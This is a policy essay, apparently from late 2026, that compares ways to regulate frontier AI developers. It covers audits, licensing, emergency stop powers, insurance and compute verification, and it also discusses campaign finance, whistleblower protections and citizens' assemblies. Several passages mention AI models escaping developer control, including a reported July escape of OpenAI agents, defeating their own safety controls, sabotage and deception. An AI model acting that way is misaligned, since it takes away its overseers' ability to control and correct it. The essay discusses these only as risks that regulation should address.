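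The bill's requirements depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the auditor would not need a full federal licence. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures are good enough. The assessor could see unredacted records at any time. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

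The standard that assessors would apply has a serious flaw. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The $2.5 trillion project in the earlier example would pass this test without its $20 billion safeguard, even though it would prevent $50 billion in expected harm. A better standard would also require any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

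The usual objection to audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in an experiment with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The same payment system could work for AI audits, although judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke.

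Auditors are also scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no independent market for AI audits exists yet, so the government should do the work first and hand it over gradually. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) prefers private assessors because it considers them more agile than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. The case for government assessment is stronger for now, because there aren't yet enough private auditors to compete with one another. Auditors also have no power to stop a developer unless a regulator enforces their findings.

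### Licensing

Under a licensing law like the one the United States has for new drugs, a company must get a regulator's approval before it releases a powerful model or, in stricter versions, before it trains one. The company submits evidence that the model is safe. The regulator runs its own tests and then approves the model, refuses it or sets conditions, such as keeping the weights on the company's own servers. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays off the market.

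*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* includes licensing among the powers an independent AI regulator might have. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, but it did not pass. Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act would require developers to get a licence for each model.

The main difficulty with licensing is that nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. Drug companies can run controlled trials, but a model can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. A regulator might therefore approve nothing, or approve models on evidence that only looks rigorous. The best reply is that a licence can cover particular dangers instead of safety in general. Examiners can test whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon and whether thieves could steal its weights. They can also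 allow a small release before a wider one.

The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. In June 2026, a developer published a blueprint that would require tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The centre could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if the tests were late. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore warns that this requirement is only as strong as the centre's capacity. The 1938 drug law also let companies go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline, until Congress changed the rule in 1962. But if companies had to wait for the regulator, an understaffed agency could delay a harmless model indefinitely. One compromise would be to let the regulator extend the deadline once, if it gives written reasons that the company can challenge in court.

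### Power to stop a model

A blocking power lets companies proceed without approval but lets the government intervene. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

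This sequence is much safer than the one in Anthropic's leaked draft, which would have required the government to persuade a judge first. The power would also have covered OpenAI's July test, because it extends to unreleased models.

A company that breaks an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about 7% of revenue. Some companies might pay that to stay ahead, but the bill also makes deliberate violations a crime, which should worry executives more.

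Two days after OpenAI disclosed its accident, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Requiring a working switch is useful whichever department gives the order, because a company can't shut down a model it no longer controls.

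The main weakness of emergency powers is that they require a disaster to be "imminent". By the time that is clear, a model may already have copied itself or a thief may have taken its weights. Officials may also hesitate to halt a product that millions of people use. A good solution is to agree on warning signs beforehand, such as a model defeating its own safety controls, and to require a temporary halt whenever one appears. Officials would then have to explain a decision to lift the halt, which is easier to defend in public than a decision to impose one.

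### Liability with insurance

A liability law lets victims collect damages, and compulsory insurance makes it more likely that there is money to pay them. An insurer would estimate the chance of a disaster, set a price for covering it and insist on precautions, much as a fire insurer may insist on sprinklers. A company that no insurer would cover could not operate. Insurers, unlike officials, would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

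But insurers estimate risks mainly from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. A single failure could also affect many customers at once. Insurers would probably cap payouts or exclude the worst harms, which are the main reason for the law.

Nuclear power offers the best model for insuring against AI accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care whether the others are careful. AI companies could afford a larger fund, though no fund could cover every harm that people fear from AI.

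The June draft would have protected auditors from claims over models they had audited. This would have attracted people to a new profession but left them with less to lose from a careless audit. Insurance can encourage caution, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a dangerous project.

### International verification

Countries that agree to limit AI development would need a way to catch cheating. First, they would choose a limit that inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used to train one model. Each country would then declare its large data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would compare those declarations with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Finally, inspectors would check how the chips had been used. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training.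 The developer would provide a record of the training, and inspectors could rerun small parts of it to see whether they produced the same snapshots.

Better software is the main threat to this system. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 90,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in two years and would be far easier to hide. The countries could lower the limit every year, but then it would start to cover ordinary businesses. The best reply is that inspections would help even if they worked for only a few years. While neither country could secretly train a much stronger model, researchers would have time to make such models safer.

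Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. For 13 years, they checked what left the gates. Missiles are easier to count than AI computations, but the arrangement shows that two countries can verify compliance without trusting each other.

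Current efforts are much more modest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from looking like an attack, but neither side could use it to check whether the other is telling the truth. The June draft would have excluded China from American-led coalitions on technical standards unless the US trade representative certified that it followed world trade rules. That might protect the standards from Chinese influence, but it would not help bring the second-largest AI power under common rules.

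### The live proposals

The table compares the main American proposals as of 5 December 2026. The details for the FRONTIER Act come from the July bill.

| Proposal | Information | Power to stop a project | Technical staff | Reach across borders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed audits | Courts could order firms to comply | $100 million a year authorised for CAISI | Standards coalitions, normally without China | Draft only, replaced in July |
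| FRONTIER Act (July, revised in November) | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | New Commerce official, private assessors | Firms that do business in the US | Revised summary published, full text to follow |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks | Emergency orders | No budget in the sponsors' announcement | None in the sponsors' announcement | Outline published, full text to follow |
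| Amodei's plan (November) | Risk assessments, tests, evaluators inside firms | Government could block risky training | Outside evaluators | Talks with China, export controls | Outline by one company's chief executive |
| Altman and Brockman's limits (November) | Measured ability of each model | Firms would stop at a limit until they showed adequate safeguards | Not settled | Any lab that agreed | Proposal only |
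| Sanders and Casar's ban (September) | Would need tests for forbidden traits | Ban and pause in law | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Would need similar bans abroad | Introduced, not passed |
| White House Accord (September) | Internal safety teams, outside auditors | None, since it is voluntary | Firms' own staff and auditors | Six American firms | Auditors due by 31 December, standards by 31 January |

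All pending bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

#### The two House plans

On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would combine civil penalties with an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act the same day, Targeted News Service reported. Both House plans would preserve stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Jacobs calls her plan "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

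This change meets one of the demands that Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups made in a September letter to the Senate. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set safety standards. The June draft would have done little to meet that demand, because CAISI's guidelines would have been voluntary. The July bill would have gone further by requiring the Commerce Department to write minimum requirements for safety plans within 180 days.

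Together, the House plans come closest to meeting the domestic requirements for information and authority. They do much less about staff, even though the secretary needs good advice to issue sound emergency orders.

#### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's plan is the only one in the table that deals directly with AI speeding up AI research without calling for a ban. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Evaluators could use the time to look for signs of sabotage or deception.

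If a company builds a much stronger model every 120 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to 180 to 210 days if the company stopped work during the wait. But it could keep working with its older model, so the actual delay would be shorter. It could also release a series of slightly better models and argue that none was "much stronger" than the one before, so officials would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

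Outsiders can't tell from a finished product which model helped build it, so the plan depends on evaluators who work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily, but a company could withdraw voluntary access when it mattered most. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. There is no bill to enact it yet.

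#### A limit based on predicting text

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring the gap by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

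Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the words that actually appeared the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, a model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the square root of 2 × 8. On average, it would be as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit would forbid scores below a certain number. The measure is attractive because it is a single number and because models have generally become more capable as they have become better at predicting text.

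Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's scores on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. A model can become much better at programming this way without becoming any better at predicting text, so a company could stop just short of the limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning.

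Kaplan works for a rival, but his objection is sound. A limit on perplexity alone would slow one way of improving models but leave another open. A law could use perplexity as one warning sign alongside tests of what models can do.

#### The ban and the Accord

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Its authority to stop a project is the strongest in the table, but someone must still make the technical judgment of whether a system has a forbidden trait. Reason warns in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That would be easier to explain to voters, but inspectors would have trouble deciding which systems it covers, since AI already writes much of the code at leading labs.

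The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is the only proposal already in operation, but it has the least legal force. The six companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the first auditors will start work before they know what standards the companies must meet. The Accord could still be useful if it trains auditors who could work under a later law.

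### Who would do the work?

Three government bodies already test frontier models or enforce rules for them. None of them meets all four requirements.

| Body | Staff and money | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A few dozen staff in 2025, up to $10 million in the 2024 federal budget | Tests models by agreement with companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Tests models by agreement with companies |
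| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, paid from EU funds | Can demand documents, test models, restrict them or order their withdrawal from the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

The Biden administration set up the American centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It can publish guidelines and run tests, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

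The British institute has more money and a larger technical team, but no greater legal power. Companies give it access partly because its findings are useful to them and partly because refusing would look bad. Those reasons may not be enough when the institute is about to report something that would delay a valuable product.

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack, and has been able to use them since August 2026. But its staff also work on research, business support and other parts of the AI Act, so only some of them examine frontier models. Its authority depends mainly on a model being on the European market, so it could have little authority over a company that tests a dangerous system in California or uses it only for its own research.

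The three could share the work. British testers could show European officials what to look for, and a European order could make a company fix a fault everywhere. But companies share secrets with the British institute on the understanding that it will protect them, and they might share less if its findings could lead to a European fine.

By a rough estimate, a competent American AI regulator would cost $50 million a year. Suppose five developers each release four important models a year, and eight people spend six weeks testing each one. That is 960 weeks of work, or about 21 full-time staff. Four permanent evaluators inside each company would add 20. If lawyers, managers and people who design new tests tripled the total, the regulator would need about 125 people, at $400,000 each for pay and overheads.

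Money is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because the June draft's $100 million a year would pay for all of them and leave half for computing power. That is ten times what Congress allowed the institute in 2024, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 staff and a budget of almost $1 billion, although it oversees many more sites.

But after authorising spending, Congress must still provide the money in a separate budget law. The centre would also have to compete with AI companies to hire 125 people. The June draft would have let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale.

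### Why can't companies simply agree to slow down?

The quickest way out of the AI labs' prisoner's dilemma would be for their chief executives to meet and agree on a pace of development, but American law makes this risky.

The Sherman Act, the 1890 law that broke up Standard Oil, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If two carmakers agree to delay a better engine, their customers lose the improvement and neither company fears losing sales to the other. An agreement to delay a better AI model could harm customers in the same way. A company that loses such a case must normally pay three times the damage it caused.

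AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety reasons might still break antitrust law. In 1978 a society of American engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument, saying that Congress had already chosen competition and that companies could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would have to explain why their case was different.

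In September, the leaders of rival companies backed the slowdown proposed in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Days later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

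The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements. The plaintiffs would need evidence of an actual agreement, and several people can endorse the same idea without making one. The law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers. Altman and Brockman's proposal would carry more risk if labs adopted it privately, because they would be promising one another not to improve their products beyond a certain level.

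Besides the legal danger, a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could preserve their lead, and smaller rivals and customers would have no say in its terms. Dave Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, supports slowing the race but objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

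Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the Chamber. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it would challenge a plan they submit, but customers can still sue.

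In a 2015 cybersecurity law, Congress made a narrow exception to antitrust law that lets companies share information about attacks. A similar exception could let AI developers warn one another about model escapes and failed safeguards. It would not have to let them agree on when to train or release models. If the government set limits on training and release by law, companies would not need a private agreement, and the limits would also bind developers unwilling to join one.

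## How could lawmakers and regulators be made less dependent on AI firms?

The members of Congress who decide on any limits to AI training will have to fund their next campaigns, and the officials who enforce those limits will often need technical help from AI firms. Most proposals for reducing these two kinds of dependence are older than the AI industry, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

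### What the Supreme Court forbids

American law treats giving money to a candidate differently from spending it on one's own advertisements. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to a law that capped both. According to Justia's summary, the court upheld the $1,000 limit on a person's gift to a candidate because large gifts can buy improper influence. It struck down the spending limits because they directly restricted political speech. The court also upheld disclosure rules and public funding of campaigns, but said that a government may not restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively greater voice.

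In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that companies may also spend without limit on elections if they act independently of candidates, reasoning that such spending can't corrupt the candidates. The FEC, the federal agency that enforces campaign finance law, notes that the ruling left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* explains that two months later an appeals court created super PACs by removing the cap on gifts to groups that only spend independently. Marc Andreessen can therefore give a candidate only a few thousand dollars directly, but he can give $25 million to a super PAC that campaigns for the same person.

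On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court also removed the limits on how much political parties can spend in coordination with their candidates, though Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the limits on individual gifts to parties and candidates survived. Capping what AI investors spend on elections would require either a court that reads the First Amendment differently or a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 states. Campaign Legal Center wants the current legal framework overturned. Meanwhile, it recommends something the existing rulings allow, which is stricter checks on whether super PACs are really independent of the candidates they help.

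### Disclosure

Disclosure is the safest reform legally, since eight of the nine justices supported it in *Citizens United*. Super PACs already have to name their donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit or a new company that doesn't name its own funders. A stronger law would require disclosure of the person or business that originally gave the money. Arizona voters approved such a law in 2022 with 72% of the vote. It requires groups that spend more than $50,000 on a statewide campaign to name the original source of any gift above $5,000. A federal version would show who was behind the Delaware companies that Leading the Future used, and who gives to Public First Action.

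Voters learn from disclosure only if someone tells them about it, as Annie Andrews did in South Carolina. Politicians also learn from it which billionaire they have angered, so disclosure may strengthen a threat as well as expose it. Donors have an interest in privacy too, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state lists of their major donors. Enforcement is also a problem because the FEC needs four votes to act, and one party may hold at most three of its six seats.

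### Public money for small donors

Public funding gives candidates another way to pay for a campaign. In New York City, candidates who accept spending limits receive eight dollars of public money for each dollar of a small donation, so a resident's $250 donation to a mayoral candidate becomes $2,250. The Brennan Center and the Campaign Finance Institute compared the city's 2009 council races, which had a six-to-one match, with State Assembly races in the same neighbourhoods, which had no match. Almost 90% of the city's census block groups had at least one small donor to a council candidate, but only about 30% had one to an Assembly candidate. Council and Assembly races differ in other ways, so matching may not account for the whole gap.

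Seattle gives each resident four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates. The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared its elections with those in similar cities and found that the vouchers increased the number of donors by about 350%, total contributions by 53% and the number of candidates by 86%. Sitting council members also did worse. But in a typical election, fewer than one in ten residents have used the vouchers.

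A national programme that matched small donations could help candidates survive an attack by a super PAC. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores. To raise that much from $200 donations, a candidate would need 40,000 donors. With a six-to-one match, each donation would be worth $1,400, and about 5,700 donors would be enough, unless the programme capped the total match, as most do. The government could not simply send more money to a candidate under attack, because the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave extra money to candidates with less (OPB, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*, 2026).

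Matching also tempts people to cheat, because a false $250 donation can bring in $2,000 of public money. New York's campaign finance board refused to match donations to Mayor Eric Adams after federal prosecutors accused him of using straw donors, people who give someone else's money in their own names. The Justice Department later dropped the case. Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, objects that small donors tend to favour more extreme candidates. He may be right, but a member of Congress who relies on thousands of partisan donors still depends less on a few AI investors.

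### Montana and Hawaii

Two states are trying to get around the *Citizens United* ruling through corporate law. Center for American Progress' *The Corporate Power Reset That Makes Citizens United Irrelevant* sets out the theory, developed by Tom Moore, a former FEC lawyer. A company has only the powers that a state gives it. States once granted these powers narrowly and have always kept the right to change them. Citizens United, the group in the case, was a Virginia nonprofit, and Virginia gave its companies the same powers as a person. Moore argues that if a state withholds the power to spend on politics, a company's right to do so has no effect, just as a right to fly would be useless to people, who can't fly.

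Hawaii's legislature was the first to adopt the idea, in Act 11. The governor signed the act in May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Montana voters approved Initiative 194 by 65% to 34% on 3 November, according to *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Buchanan, 2026). The initiative takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes. Both laws cover nonprofits and trade associations as well as businesses.

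Opponents of Montana's initiative sued before the Associated Press had called the result. The plaintiffs include the state Republican Party, which is not a corporation but says it benefits from corporate spending, according to *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (Winger, 2026). In Hawaii, a local think tank and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have each sued over Act 11. The Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) calls the law a sweeping ban on political speech. One judge has both cases and had not ruled on blocking the law by 13 November, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by a group that supports the law.

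Hawaii's defence also depends on politics. The attorney general's term ends on 7 December, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urges state senators to ask her intended successor where he stands. Not all the opposition comes from business. The national American Civil Liberties Union has sided with the challengers, and Silvert (2026) says in *The ACLU Didn't Need To Join This Fight* that he gave up his membership as a result.

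Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026) collects the legal arguments for and against the plan. Floyd Abrams, who helped win *Citizens United*, calls it an unconstitutional attempt to get around the ruling. Ilya Shapiro, a constitutional scholar, says a state can't make people give up free speech in return for permission to form a company. In the plan's defense, Jill Fisch of the University of Pennsylvania notes that nobody thought the old limits on corporate powers were unconstitutional. Daniel Greenwood of Hofstra University says rejecting the plan would cast doubt on every state's right to amend its company law.

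The opponents will probably win. If Moore's theory were right, a state could also withhold the power to criticise the governor, and no court would accept that. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) similarly argues that Hawaii has merely relabelled speech as a power. Both laws also exempt news, which weakens the states' case because it suggests that they are choosing among kinds of speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending without hearing oral argument.

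The plan would also limit AI money less than its supporters might hope. Greenwood thinks it has the best chance if it clearly regulates Montana's own corporations, but OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. As Moore admits, the plan wouldn't stop rich people from spending their own money, and a few of them supplied much of Leading the Future's funding. It would make such donors spend openly instead of through shell companies, so it may work mainly as a disclosure law.

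### Expertise inside government

Even if Congress took no money from AI firms, it would need experts to explain the firms' models. The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, but an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. In 2002, Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pay more than other agencies. Staff turnover fell, although the end of the dot-com boom had also left staff with fewer other jobs to move to. Paying 125 AI specialists $200,000 each above the normal limit would cost $25 million a year, slightly less than Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

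Share ownership is another obstacle besides pay, because a recruit who owns shares in an AI company normally has to sell them or stay out of decisions that affect it. Members of Congress earn $174,000 and may also dislike voting to pay officials twice that.

Congress had its own technical advisers from the 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. The office had a staff of about 140 and wrote reports for congressional committees. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could reopen the office just by funding it. A small office could tell members which test results to ask AI companies for, although it would not let Congress check results that a company keeps secret.

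The movement of staff between government and firms is harder to fix. Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients were evidently paying for the connection. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who went on to private law firms had often been tougher enforcers, perhaps because tough enforcement let them show their skill.

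These results favour a long ban on lobbying former colleagues over a ban on returning to industry. An engineer who had to spend two years away from frontier AI would lose much of what made her valuable, and few good engineers would accept a government job on those terms.

Publicly owned computers would let academics and officials do research without relying on a company's machines. Britain opened one, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The US government's pilot of a national AI research resource has relied partly on donations of computing and services from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so its users still depend partly on AI companies. No public cluster can train models like those trained in data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. Testing a model takes much less computing, but testers still need access to the model. Public computing therefore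 helps most with open-weight models, and helps with closed ones only if a law makes companies provide access.

### Employees who report risks

Employees often know about a danger before any official does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed more of them than the SEC or the auditors. In health care, where a whistleblower can collect part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Most whistleblowers whose names were public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or been given different work.

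American law mainly protects people who report crimes or broken rules, and a dangerous AI model may not involve either. A bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would also protect employees who report a substantial danger to public safety. California's SB 53 already covers some reports of catastrophic risk, but a dispute at OpenAI suggests its protection is too narrow.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what information was involved.

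Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the July escape of its agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to a letter from the three, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three also wrote that they feared how OpenAI had described the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly.

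Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company may enforce its rules most strictly against people it finds troublesome. Nobody can decide between them without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI is right, the remaining staff can't see the evidence, so some may become more cautious.

SB 53 would probably not settle the dispute. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. METR is none of these, and a routine conversation with an evaluator may not describe a specific danger. A better law would protect honest communication with any outside evaluator that a company has hired or the law requires. It would also let a judge or labour agency read the disputed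 messages in private. It would need an exception for information such as model weights and passwords, since a thief could use them to cause the harm the law is meant to prevent.

### Breaking up or separating firms

Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found that American companies tended to spend more on lobbying after they merged than they had spent separately. Breaking up large technology firms might therefore reduce their political activity. It would also give the government more suppliers to choose from. The Defense Department was able to do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. In *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, the bioethicist James calls for using antitrust law against technology monopolies and for experiments in running the most powerful AI as a public utility or under public ownership, but he says little about how those experiments would work.

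The main objection to adding competitors is that they may race harder. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. It finds that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The model assumes that the first team to succeed gains an enormous advantage, which may not be true if rivals can quickly copy its work. But the objection is still serious, because AI companies act as if being first matters a great deal.

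A separation rule can avoid this problem because it stops a company from owning two businesses with conflicting interests and does not add another developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers while also investing in them or building competing models. In a January 2025 report, the Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships can make it harder for developers to change suppliers and can give cloud companies sensitive information. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced, such as coal. Three years later, the Supreme Court let railways keep their shares in coal companies, which left a large gap in the rule. A modern version would have to cover minority stakes from the start. One drawback of separation is that a developer without a rich parent company may be under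 more pressure to release products early.

Existing antitrust law is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in 2020 and won in 2024, but in 2025 the judge refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition. The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025, almost five years after filing it. Being large isn't illegal, and several frontier developers compete with one another, so a separation rule for AI would need a new law.

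### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen partly by lottery, who study a question and recommend what to do about it. For Britain's climate assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered. A computer then chose 110 of them at random, while ensuring the group resembled the country in age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and concern about climate change. Members usually meet over several weekends to question experts and campaigners, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator and vote on recommendations.

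People chosen this way have no campaign to pay for, and companies can't court them years in advance. But only about 6% of the households in the British case produced a volunteer, and volunteers may differ from their neighbours in ways that quotas don't correct. The organisers also choose the question and the experts, and many of the best-informed experts on AI work for the companies.

Governments have treated the results very differently:

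| Assembly | Members | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | Allow same-sex marriage, among other changes | 62% voted for it in a 2015 referendum |
| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 citizens and a chair | Allow abortion, among other changes | 66% voted to lift the constitutional ban in 2018 |
| Ireland, 2020–21 | 99 citizens and a chair | Rewrite the constitution's clauses on women and the family | The government changed the wording, and voters rejected both amendments in 2024 |
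| France, 2019–20 | 150 citizens | 149 measures on climate | President Macron rejected three at once, and a 2021 law weakened many others |
| France, 2022–23 | 184 citizens | Allow assisted dying (76% in favour) | The National Assembly first approved a bill in May 2025 |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 citizens | Nine messages about AI in Europe | Officials received them, with no duty to act |

Ireland's two successes involved changes to the constitution, which require a referendum, so once the government accepted each recommendation it had to let voters decide. Most AI questions would lack this advantage. Macron had promised to pass the French climate proposals on "without filter", but nothing required him to, and the members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

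Assemblies on AI have had even less influence. The Belgian panel first met in February 2024, too late to affect the main European law on AI, the AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on two months earlier. In 2023 Meta paid for a similar exercise, in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave, but Meta could decide what to do with the results. An assembly would have more effect if it met before legislators wrote a bill and the law required them to vote on each recommendation within, say, six months. They could still reject every recommendation, but they would have to do so in public, whereas the Senate never had to vote on the 2022 bill to restrain online platforms.

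### Who would pass these reforms?

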